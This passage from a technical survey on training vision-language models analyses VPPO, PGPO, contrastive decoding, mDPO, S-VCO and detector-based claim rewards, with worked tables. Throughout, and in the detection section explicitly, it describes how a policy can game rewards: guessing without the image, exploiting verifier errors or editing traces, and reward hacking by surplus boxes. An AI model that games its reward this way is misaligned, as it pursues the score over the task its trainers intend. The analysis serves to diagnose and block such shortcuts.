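The divergence can also guide which tokens get the most weight when the policy learns from a correct or incorrect answer. The policy then gets no separate reward for changing its output. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) call their version Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO) in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*.

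In responses by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to MathVerse questions that depend heavily on the diagram, only a few tokens had a high divergence, mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. Under GRPO, much of the update therefore goes to tokens that have little to do with the image.

VPPO makes two changes. Within each rollout, it keeps the 40% of tokens with the highest divergence and blocks the update for the rest. It also multiplies the advantage of the whole rollout by

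$$\alpha_i=a_{\min}+(a_{\max}-a_{\min})\,\frac{\bar S_i-\min_j\bar S_j}{\max_j\bar S_j-\min_j\bar S_j}$$

where $\bar S_i$ is the rollout's average divergence and the minimum and maximum cover the whole training batch. The lower bound $a_{\min}$ is 0.9, and the upper bound changes during training. With $m_{i,t}$ equal to 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for the others, each token has the advantage $m_{i,t}\,\alpha_i\,A_i$.

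A larger $\alpha_i$ makes a negative advantage more negative, so the policy gains nothing by increasing the divergence on a wrong answer. In the five-rollout example, VPPO would give a larger penalty to the rollout that said "green" after looking at the stem than to the one that blindly guessed "brown".

VPPO also does little to discourage correct guesses made without using the image. It always keeps 40% of the tokens, even in a rollout where every divergence is close to zero. Such a rollout still gets 0.9 times its usual advantage, so training continues to reinforce the language prior.

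Huang and colleagues argue that VPPO makes training more stable because it reduces the variance of the update to about $0.4\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]$ times that of GRPO. But the 0.4 is just the share of tokens kept, so the formula gives the same reduction for a random 40% and cannot justify choosing the visually dependent tokens.

VPPO's reported average accuracy improvements over its baseline are 19.2% for a 7B model and 7.6% for a 32B model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, GRPO alone raised the 7B model's average in mathematics by 19 points, so a gain of this size is weak evidence of what VPPO adds to ordinary training. A later paper introducing another method provides better evidence: it compared retrained versions of GRPO, DAPO, PAPO and VPPO, and VPPO performed best of these four.

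#### Stronger weights for fewer tokens

That later method is Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), which Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, designed to replace VPPO's yes-or-no selection with graded weights. For each token, PGPO computes the divergence $S_t$ between the outputs with the image and with text alone. It takes $\ln(1+S_t)$, so that extreme values count for less, and rescales the results within the response to a score $I_t$ between 0 and 1. The weight before normalization is

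$$\omega_t=\begin{cases}I_t/0.4 & \text{if } I_t<0.4\\[2pt] 1+2\,\dfrac{I_t-0.4}{0.6} & \text{if } I_t\ge 0.4\end{cases}$$

PGPO then multiplies all the weights by a common factor so that they add up to the number of tokens. Unlike VPPO, it therefore keeps the total credit of the response unchanged.

Suppose a correct ten-word answer, "The peel is green and its stem is brown here", has one token per word and an advantage of 0.82. The divergence is 0.83 for "green", 0.40 for "brown", 0.10 each for "peel" and "stem", and 0.02 for each of the other six words. For VPPO, $\alpha_i$ is 1.

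| Token | Divergence | GRPO advantage | VPPO advantage | PGPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 4.81 |
| brown | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.36 |
| peel, stem (each) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| each of the other six | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of credit for "green" and "brown" | | 20% | 50% | 87% |

GRPO gives the two color words a fifth of the credit. VPPO raises their share to half by excluding six other words, but does not strengthen the training signal for either color word. PGPO makes the signal for "green" almost six times as strong.

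This helps when a misread color caused a wrong answer, because PGPO concentrates the penalty on that color. But if the model read both colors correctly and then reasoned incorrectly, the correct color words still receive most of the penalty, because PGPO weights tokens by how much they depended on the image, not by whether they caused the error.

Keeping the total weight constant also does not limit the weight of any single token. If one word in a 200-token response depends heavily on the image and the rest depend on it very little, that word could receive most of the weight for all 200 tokens. A trainer should therefore record the largest weight as well as the total.

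Blind guesses keep their full credit under PGPO. Rescaling gives the token that depends most on the image a score close to 1, unless the differences between tokens are extremely small. Even if the largest divergence in a blind response is only 0.001, PGPO still treats that token as highly visual. The trainer would avoid this by lowering the credit of the whole response when the divergence is below a set minimum.

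Comparing with text alone introduces another distortion. A phrase such as "in the image" becomes unlikely when there is no image, even though it doesn't describe what the image shows, so PGPO may give such phrases extra credit. Masking or replacing the image would reduce this effect because the policy would still receive an image.

Ye, Li and colleagues present evidence that the divergence tracks useful information. On average, it was higher for words that GPT-5 judged impossible to infer without the image than for other words. In image captions, it was also higher on average for words naming objects that were really there than for words naming invented ones. However, the word for a misread object can also have a high divergence.

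The PGPO paper reports that the method improved accuracy by 18.7% on average over seven benchmarks and outperformed VPPO at both the 3B and 7B model sizes. Its lead was largest on benchmarks such as Geometry3K, MathVerse and MMMU-Pro, which suggests that stronger weights can help on visual questions. But the reward still depends only on the final answer, so better accuracy could also come from habits that do not require the image.

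The methods differ in what they require and which shortcuts they still allow. Only GMRL needs new annotation, because a trainer has to know where the decisive evidence is.

| Method | Altered view | Where the signal applies | Extra forward passes per rollout | Annotation beyond answers | Remaining shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Random patches blackened | Every token | 1 | None | Make the response ever less likely under the mask |
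| DVRP | Random patches masked; noise added | Every token | 2 | None | React to the mask but not to noise |
| CPPO | Most of the image masked or cropped; mild color or geometric changes | Half the tokens in above-average rollouts | 2 | None | React slightly to masks and crops |
| GMRL | Noise over the decisive region | Whole rollout | 1 | Box around the region | Write longer responses or use unrelated words with high divergence |
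| Video-R1 | Frames shuffled | Whole rollout | Additional rollouts with shuffled frames | None | Do worse on shuffled frames |
| VPPO | Uninformative copy of the image | 40% of tokens, with a weight for each rollout | 1 | None | Guess correctly without the image, for at least 90% of the usual advantage |
| PGPO | No image | Each token, by its relative divergence | 1 | None | Guess correctly without the image, for full credit |

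## Visual contrastive decoding and training on image contrasts

PAPO and the methods built on it train a policy by comparing its output on an intact image with its output on a damaged copy. Two years before PAPO, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) used the same comparison to choose words as an already trained model generates text, with no further training. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed VCD to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that are not in the image. Later methods use image contrasts in training, and some of them replace the damaged copy with a second meaningful image.

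### How VCD chooses a word

At each step, VCD runs the model on the image $v$ and again on a copy $v'$ covered in random noise. Each run gives every word in the vocabulary a logit, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. VCD combines the two sets of logits for the question $x$:

$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y)=\operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\operatorname{logit}(y\mid v,x)-\alpha\operatorname{logit}(y\mid v',x)\big]$$

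The contrast weight $\alpha$ is 0 in ordinary decoding, and Leng and colleagues set it to 1. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant shared by all words, so when $\alpha = 1$ each word's score is proportional to $p^2/p'$, where $p$ is the word's probability with the full image and $p'$ is its probability with the noisy one.

Visual contrastive decoding assumes that adding noise to an image hides the visual evidence but leaves the model's language prior intact. In one example, Leng and colleagues add more and more noise to a photograph of a black banana. The probability of "black" falls, and the model starts to favor "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the logits for the noisy image from those for the original should therefore cancel the prior's influence.

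Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a table and has to name the next object.

| Word | Full image, $p$ | Distorted image, $p'$ | $p^2/p'$ | VCD probability without cutoff | VCD probability with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.50 | 0.6000 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| knife | 0.30 | 0.1000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| spoon | 0.19 | 0.2999 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| comet | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

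"Comet" gets the highest score although the model gives it a probability of only 1% with the full image, because that is still 100 times its probability with the distorted one. VCD therefore adds a plausibility cutoff, which keeps a word only if

$$p(y\mid v,x)\ \ge\ \beta\,\max_w p(w\mid v,x)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the value Leng and colleagues used, a word needs a probability of at least 0.05 to remain a candidate here. This cutoff removes "comet", leaving "knife" with the highest score.

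The cutoff does not check whether a word is true. If "comet" had a probability of 0.06 and "fork" 0.45, "comet" would pass, score 36 and receive 96% of the probability. *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports that contrastive decoding sometimes produces invalid tokens and abrupt changes of meaning. The formula also changes "fork" to "knife" whichever of the two the object is, so the change can introduce an error instead of correcting one.

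### The same ratio as a training signal

Taking the logarithm of the score shows how VCD relates to the masked-image term in PAPO:

$$\ln\frac{p^2}{p'}=\ln p+\ln\frac{p}{p'}$$

VCD adds the log ratio $\ln(p/p')$ to each word's ordinary log-probability. The average of this log ratio over responses sampled with the full image is the KL divergence that PAPO increases. This divergence is 0.20 nats for the words in the table.

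"Comet" has by far the largest log ratio, 4.6, but contributes only 0.05 nats because the model rarely picks it. If training moved 0.10 of probability from "fork" to "comet" without changing the output for the distorted image, the divergence would rise to 0.85 nats. Both methods can favor a word only because it is improbable without the image. VCD limits this with its cutoff, which PAPO lacks.

### Where VCD's gains come from

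Leng and colleagues tested VCD mainly on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present. On one question set, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, from 83.3% to 87.7%. The largest gain across all sets and models was 5.8 points. The baseline sampled each answer from the model's probabilities instead of using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable answer.

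The precision and recall in the same results show that the model said "Yes" more often. On the set above, the share of "Yes" answers rose from 39.5% to 45.5%, closer to the correct 50%. On a harder set, where the absent objects are ones that often occur in such scenes, it rose from 54% to 62%. Accuracy there improved by 0.9 points, but the model claimed to see 37% of the absent objects, up from 30%.

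#### A shift toward "Yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that this shift and the cutoff produce the gains. They used greedy decoding with LLaVA-1.5-7B to study the shift alone.

| Input and decoding | Random absent objects (COCO): accuracy | "Yes" answers | Likely absent objects (GQA): accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
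| Noisy image alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

With the noisy image, the model answered "No" more often but did not invent more objects. Subtracting the logits from the noisy image therefore pushed the final answer toward "Yes", which helped where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely and hurt where it had done so too often.

Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that use no contrast. One adds an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the COCO set in the table, VCD reached 88.6%, the instruction 87.6%, and the forced answer 89.6%. For a 13-billion-parameter model, both sham methods beat VCD.

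The shift does not explain every result. Leng and colleagues raised the accuracy of InstructBLIP, another open model, from 80.7% to 84.5% on the same kind of COCO questions, while its share of "Yes" answers fell from about 48% to 45%. Yin and colleagues did not test sham methods on InstructBLIP.

#### The cutoff makes sampling nearly greedy

In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model is asked whether an image contains a cell phone, which it does not. The model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The cutoff is 9.12%, which removes "Yes" and makes the model answer "No" every time, without any contrast.

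To measure this effect, they applied the cutoff alone to sampled answers. On GQA, averaged across three models and three question sets, the cutoff alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points and VCD raised it by 2.0, so the cutoff can explain about 70% of the improvement. They conclude that it accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

The case against the contrast is stronger for captions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image, so lower is better.

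| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, contrast and cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the cutoff made the captions worse for all three models. Replacing the contrast with small random numbers also gave a better result on LLaVA-1.5, 51.4%.

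Bendre and colleagues also tested whether VCD pushed against LLaVA-1.5's wrong "Yes" answers on POPE more than its right ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right "Yes", VCD pushed harder against the wrong one 52.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "Yes". Adding one constant, which contains no information about any image, to the "Yes" score on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than VCD or either of two related methods achieved. That gain is inflated because they chose the best constant on the same questions.

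#### A test where "Yes" cannot help

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, removed both confounds. Their benchmark shows 2,000 photographs, each with five named objects to choose from, so a general tendency to say "Yes" gives no advantage. They read the logits before applying any cutoff. For a present object $g$ and an absent object $h$, they calculate

$$\text{margin change}=\big[\ell(g)-\ell'(g)\big]-\big[\ell(h)-\ell'(h)\big]$$

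where $\ell$ is the logit from the ordinary pass and $\ell'$ the one from the contrasting pass. A positive value means that the contrast favors the object that is really there. With "knife" as $g$ and "fork" as $h$, the change is $\ln 3-\ln(0.5/0.6)=1.28$. If the photograph shows a fork, it is −1.28.

They compared VCD with three methods that change something other than the pixels. ICD puts a misleading instruction before the question, SID keeps only the least relevant visual tokens, and AvisC alters the visual representations according to attention. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one correct option.

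| Method | Questions with a positive margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD introduced more errors than it corrected, and a stronger contrast made the results worse. Across four models and two question formats, it lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations and left it unchanged in the other. VCD shifted the larger LLaVA model toward the right object on 61% of the questions, yet accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%, which can happen when the shifts toward the wrong object are large.

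These results also limit the general case against contrastive decoding, since the other three methods helped this model. The SID result may be compatible with that of Bendre and colleagues, who found that SID moved wrong "Yes" answers toward "Yes" by 1.6 log-odds and right ones by 3.1. Both kinds of answer become more affirmative on a yes-or-no question, but in a list of objects, a present object gains an advantage of about 1.5 log-odds over an absent one. The corresponding difference for VCD is only 0.3.

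The margin is also an imperfect measure, because a contrast that merely strengthened every existing preference would increase it wherever the model already favored the right object. Strengthening preferences can likewise raise the accuracy of sampled answers, the measure Chen and colleagues report. They tested only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, so AvisC's success may not carry over to newer models.

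#### Other contrasting images

The choice of contrast matters, but no type of altered image works best in every case. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared noise, a missing image, a blurred image and an image with edits meant to add the object named in the question. Of these, edited images helped InstructBLIP most on both benchmarks but did little for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE.

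*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a different, undamaged photograph for the contrast, which avoids giving the model unusual inputs. The method assumes that the language prior stays the same from one photograph to the next. However, if both photographs contain a fork, the subtraction also lowers the score of the correct word, "fork".

### Moving the contrast into the weights

VCD needs two forward passes for every word, which roughly doubles generation time, as *First Logit Boosting* (2026) points out. Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, could avoid the second pass. *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025), which applies self-distillation to hallucinations, describes the standard loss as the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. With VCD as the teacher, the student would learn to give "fork", "knife" and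 "spoon" the probabilities 0.29, 0.63 and 0.08 in a single pass.

The student would no longer need the noisy image, but it would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes, such as outputting "Yes" too often. Distilling a contrast therefore makes sense only after a test such as CONCOR has shown that the contrast favors what is in the image.

### Preference training with a corrupted image

Preference training offers a way to use the contrast without copying VCD's output. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, without sampling rollouts. Let

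$$r(y,i)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid i,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid i,q)}$$

be the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, given image $i$ and question $q$. For one image, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w,i)-r(y_l,i)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a scale unrelated to VCD's cutoff. The loss falls as the better response gains on the worse one. But the two responses may differ mainly in style, and then the policy can learn the difference from text alone.

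The image version keeps one response and compares two images, the original $i_w$ and a corrupted copy $i_l$:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w,i_w)-r(y_w,i_l)]\big)$$

mDPO makes the altered copy of the image by random cropping, and other methods add noise. Unlike PAPO's divergence, this loss depends on which response is correct and still gives a training signal when the image makes no difference to the output.

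It nevertheless shares PAPO's main shortcut. The table shows the loss for the photograph of the unripe banana with $\beta=1$.

| Change since the start of training | "Green", full image | "Green", corrupted image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| More likely with the full image | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Less likely with the corrupted image | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Less likely with both | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

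The loss is lowest in the last row, where the policy has become half as likely to give the right answer. mDPO therefore combines the image loss with ordinary DPO and a regularization term on the absolute reward $r$, which can penalize this drop. Random cropping also causes a problem when the crop still shows the banana, because "green" remains the right answer but the loss favors making it less likely.

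In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately with DPO and mDPO on the same preference data. Compared with DPO, mDPO lowered the rate of hallucinated responses from 65% to 57%, the same rate as the untrained model. It also lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 53.2 on CVBench, a test of visual skills, and from 49.2 to 41.7 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. A second model showed almost none of these losses. Training on corrupted images can therefore reduce hallucinations while weakening perception, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the image loss from that of mDPO's regularization term.

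### Two images that are each right for one answer

Wu and colleagues replace the corrupted copy with a counterfactual image, such as a blue banana paired with a yellow one. Their loss, S-VCO, also uses the policy's output with no image, written $\varnothing$. For the yellow banana and the response "yellow", the loss is

$$L(i_w,y_w,i_l)=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta_1[r(y_w,i_w)-r(y_w,\varnothing)]\big)-\ln\sigma\big(\beta_2[r(y_w,\varnothing)-r(y_w,i_l)]\big)$$

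One term rewards the policy for making "yellow" gain more with the yellow banana than with no image. The other rewards it for making "yellow" lose ground with the blue banana. S-VCO then adds the same loss with the roles reversed, so that "blue" must gain with the blue banana and lose with the yellow one:

$$L_{\text{S-VCO}}=L(i_w,y_w,i_l)+L(i_l,y_l,i_w)$$

The reversed half matters because most of the second images are synthetic. A policy could detect traces of editing and decline to answer, which would make both "yellow" and "blue" a quarter as likely with the edited image. The table compares this reaction with two others, using $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$. In the last two rows, the answer that matches each image becomes twice as likely and the other answer a quarter as likely.

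| What the policy learns | One-sided loss | S-VCO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Decline to answer when the image looks edited | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| Read the color | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Give the unusual answer when the image looks edited | 0.63 | 1.26 |

S-VCO removes the shortcut of declining to answer, which lowers the one-sided loss but raises the symmetrical one. The shortcut in the last row remains. If the edited banana always has the unusual color, a policy that detects editing can choose the right answer for both images without identifying the color.

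#### The image pairs

Wu and colleagues collected a data set called MVC, which contains about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or the positions of objects. They kept pairs that SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, rated as similar but DINOv2, trained on images alone, rated as different. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the captions as questions and answers.

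They compared the losses on this data and on VLFeedback, an ordinary preference data set. The figures are relative improvements over each untrained model, averaged across nine benchmark scores.

| Loss and training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on VLFeedback | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO on VLFeedback | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO on MVC | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO on MVC | +1.4% | +4.7% |
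| One-sided S-VCO on MVC | – | +6.0% |
| S-VCO on MVC | +12.2% | +8.6% |
| Imitation of both responses in MVC | – | −2.0% |

Changing the data improved DPO by 6.7 percentage points on the older model and 4.8 on the newer one. Changing the loss from DPO to S-VCO on the same data added another 4.6 and 3.9 points. The image pairs therefore mattered at least as much as the new loss. Training the newer model to imitate the responses made it worse, so training on both images was not enough without a loss that compared them.

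These averages exaggerate the improvement in perception. Wu and colleagues found that S-VCO helped most on benchmarks where the untrained model's score drops most without the image. But three of those benchmarks, LLaVABench, MMVet and MM-Hal, require open-ended answers, and training on conversational responses may improve the wording as well as the perception. On LLaVABench, DPO with ordinary preference data raised the newer model's score from 74.5 to 81.0, compared with 85.0 for S-VCO. Gains on the visual tests were smaller, at 3.4 points on CVBench, 4.0 on MMVP and 0.7 on RealworldQA. The older model did not improve on MMVP.

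### What a model can learn instead of content

The experiments on POPE and CONCOR demonstrate that VCD's contrast can depend on something other than image content. The evidence for training shortcuts is less direct.

#### Noise and cropping

Wu and colleagues argue that a policy trained with corrupted images can learn to reject unrealistic pictures without interpreting their content. This is plausible, since noise is easy to detect and the corrupted image is never the preferred one. Their one-sided experiment does not demonstrate this, because they used edited images instead of noisy or cropped ones. The one-sided loss also had half as many terms as S-VCO, so a weaker training signal could explain its lower score.

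A direct test would add noise that leaves the answer visible. If people can still see a green banana but the policy trained on corrupted images gives "green" a much lower probability than the starting model does, the policy has learned to react to the noise.

#### Traces of editing

S-VCO could teach a policy to associate traces of editing with unusual answers, but Wu and colleagues do not test for this. A trainer could remove this clue by passing both images through the same editor, such as by recoloring one banana blue and another yellow. Edits that leave the answer unchanged would also help, as in a third of the plots that Ye, Jiang and colleagues built. MVC offers a partial check because its position pairs come from mirroring a photograph, which leaves no traces of inpainting. If S-VCO improves accuracy on held-out inpainted pairs but not on mirrored ones, the policy may be using the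 editing traces, although the difference could also arise because position is harder for many models.

#### Distrust of common words

VCD penalizes words that are likely without the image, even when they are correct, as with "fork" in the cutlery example. A student that imitates VCD could plausibly learn to lower the probability of common words in general. The 100 answers that VCD spoiled in CONCOR are consistent with this, but Chen and colleagues did not sort them by how common the words were.

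S-VCO doesn't reward such a habit. It compares the same response under different images, so making "yellow" half as likely under every image, and with no image, leaves the loss unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't correct the habit if the policy picks it up elsewhere. A trainer should therefore test on yellow bananas as well as blue ones, and compare the absolute probability of "yellow" before and after training.

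## Rewarding claims that a detector or other verifier confirms

A claim reward reinforces statements about the image that a verifier confirms. Neither the masked-image and contrastive objectives, which compare a policy's outputs under different images, nor the reward for correct answers checks individual statements against the image. According to *Ground What You See* (2026), GRPO even makes hallucination worse by reinforcing responses that sound plausible but have no basis in the image. The usefulness of a claim reward depends on what the verifier can check and how often it is wrong.

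### From a response to a score

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with six objects: a banana, a knife, a fork, a cup, a plate and a bowl. The policy writes, "A banana lies next to a knife, and there is a spoon." A parser or language model splits this into four claims: there is a banana, there is a knife, the banana is next to the knife, and there is a spoon.

The trainer then checks each claim against evidence, which can be a list of objects that people have already marked with boxes or the output of an open-vocabulary detector. This detector is a network that takes a phrase such as "a spoon" and returns boxes, each with a score for how well it matches the phrase. A score above some threshold confirms the claim. Finally, the trainer turns the confirmations into a number and combines it with the reward for the answer.

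The choice of metric affects which responses are rewarded. Precision is the share of claims that the verifier confirms, and recall is the share of objects in the photograph that the response names. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are high. If response A makes two claims, both confirmed, and response B makes five, four of them confirmed, A has higher precision (100% versus 80%) even though B has more confirmed claims.

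| Response | Claims | Confirmed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Rewarding precision alone favors A, and a policy could maximize precision by naming only the most obvious object. F1 favors B because it also counts recall, but measuring recall requires a complete list of what the photograph shows. A detector cannot supply that list if the trainer uses it only to check the response's claims. Rewarding recall also encourages the policy to name the bowl when the question is about the color of the banana.

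### When a false claim pays

F1 has a less obvious weakness, which is that it can reward adding a claim that will probably not be confirmed. With $c$ confirmed claims out of $n$, and $m$ objects in the photograph, F1 equals $2c/(n+m)$. Adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being confirmed raises the expected F1 whenever $q>c/(n+m)$, that is, whenever $q$ exceeds half the current F1. The table shows how confident the policy behind response B would have to be in a sixth claim for adding it to raise the expected reward.

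| Reward | Chance of confirmation needed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 |
| +1 if confirmed, −4 if refuted | 0.80 |
| +1 if confirmed, −1 if refuted | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.36 |

F1 therefore encourages more guessing than the simple plus-or-minus score does.

The chance of confirmation also depends on the verifier's errors. If a detector wrongly confirms an absent object with probability $f$, naming that object under the +1/−1 reward earns $f-(1-f)=2f-1$ on average, which is positive when $f$ is above one half. This can happen in some kinds of scene even when the detector's overall error rate is much lower. For example, if the detector wrongly confirms a cup in 60% of photographs of cluttered kitchens without one, a policy that always mentions a cup in these photographs gains an average of 0.2 per photograph, and reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit.

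If a confirmed claim earns a reward of 1, raising the penalty for an unconfirmed claim from 1 to 4 raises the break-even probability of confirmation from 0.5 to 0.8. This threshold also applies to objects that are really in the image. If the detector finds a small fork only 70% of the time, correctly naming the fork has an expected reward of $0.7-4\times0.3=-0.5$, so the policy learns to leave out small forks.

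Even a perfect detector does not remove the language prior. If 70% of kitchen photographs contain a cup, a policy that always names a cup without using the image earns an average of $0.7-0.3=0.4$ per photograph. A policy that uses the image and names a cup only when one is present earns 0.7, so there is some incentive to use the image. But a correct claim made without the image still earns full credit, just as a correct answer made without it does.

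A detector can't check vague claims. It has nothing to search for in "some things on a table," so the phrase earns zero. That is more than the expected reward of −0.2 for naming an object that has a 40% chance of confirmation. Adding a recall term lowers the reward for vague descriptions but also leads to the extra guessing described above.

### Combining claims with the answer

The simplest combination adds the claim score to the answer reward with a small weight. Suppose A and B both answer correctly and the weight on F1 is 0.1. Their rewards are 1.050 and 1.073. If the group contains only A and B, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, whatever the weight. As with GMRL's small visual reward, the policy learns only from the claim score when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

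A trainer can use the claims as a gate, rewarding a correct answer only if the verifier confirms them. The policy then can't collect extra reward by adding more claims, but it also gets no credit for reading the image correctly if it then makes an arithmetic mistake.

### What a detector can and cannot confirm

In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain why a single detector score is weak evidence. The score changes with the wording of the query, and a background texture or a neighboring object can produce a high score. Detectors also use these scores to rank candidate boxes, so a score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60% probability that the object is there.

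The method queries the detector with four phrasings, such as "cup" and "a photo of a cup", and checks whether the best boxes fall on the same part of the image. It combines match strength and box agreement with a geometric mean, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 instead of the arithmetic mean of 0.5. Filtering the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B this way reduced the sentence-level hallucination rate from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting real objects would not raise that rate, so it reveals little about the filter's mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, where accepting absent objects and rejecting real ones both count as errors, accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the absent objects were common ones and by 3.2 points when they were likely to occur in the scene.

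Ren and colleagues correct finished responses rather than training a policy. Training would be a harder test, because each update would move the policy toward the objects and scenes where all four phrasings fail.

#### Mentions that are not claims

A detector can check whether an object is in the image, but not whether the response claimed it was. A checker that treats every mention of an object as a claim that it is present will mark "No cars are visible" as false when the image has no cars. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five vision-language models and separated assertions from four other uses: denials, hedges ("possibly a remote control"), purposes ("a bench for people to sit on") and depictions ("a painting of a ship").

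CHAIR, a common metric that compares the objects in a caption with annotations, counted 46% to 54% of these other mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. When a language model judged whether the caption implied that the object was present, as in the THRONE metric, the figure was 48% to 55%.

CHAIR's false positives matter more as models improve. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 of every 1,000 object mentions are not assertions, and about 63 are real hallucinations. If the error rates on the benchmark carry over to ordinary captions, CHAIR would flag about 43 of the real hallucinations and 24 harmless mentions.

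With such a checker as the reward, a policy could improve its score by no longer denying or hedging, even if it invented just as many objects. If hedged claims were exempt, the policy could instead put "possibly" before every doubtful object. Hsu and colleagues tried a text filter, but it removed real hallucinations along with the harmless mentions, probably because newer models phrase the two alike. A trainer could penalize hedged claims, but less than false assertions.

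### Rewards from annotated boxes

Annotations avoid a detector's errors, and for tasks that ask for locations they make the reward easy to compute. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, trained models with GRPO to locate, count and detect objects. For a single object, the reward is the intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and annotated boxes divided by the area they cover together. For several objects, an algorithm pairs predictions with annotations so as to maximize the total score, and the reward is

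$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(y_i,z_{\sigma(i)})$$

where $\Phi$ scores the match between prediction $y_i$ and its partner $z_{\sigma(i)}$, and $N$ is the number of predictions.

Dividing by the number of predictions makes this score a kind of precision. In the kitchen photograph, one perfect box would score 1.0, while boxes around all six objects with an overlap of 0.8 each would score only 0.8. For object detection, Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward based on F1 for the number of objects and a penalty for missed objects.

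If a reward counted only the objects found, the policy could raise it by covering the image with boxes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that VLM-R1, another method that trains on tasks with known visual answers, ran into reward hacking in object detection, meaning that the reward rose without the model getting better at the task. A detection reward has to penalize both missed objects and surplus boxes to block the two simplest forms of reward hacking.

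Yu and colleagues show that these rewards can teach localization. On RefCOCO+, where the task is to locate the object that a phrase describes, a 2-billion-parameter model's average score across loose and strict overlap requirements rose from 58.4 to 62.6. On a counting benchmark, the model gained 17.9 points. A box in the wrong place earns little reward however plausible the object is, so a language prior helps less here than in a caption. But the models did better when they answered without writing out their reasoning first, so the experiments do not test whether the skill carries over to claims made during reasoning.

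### Penalizing only the false words

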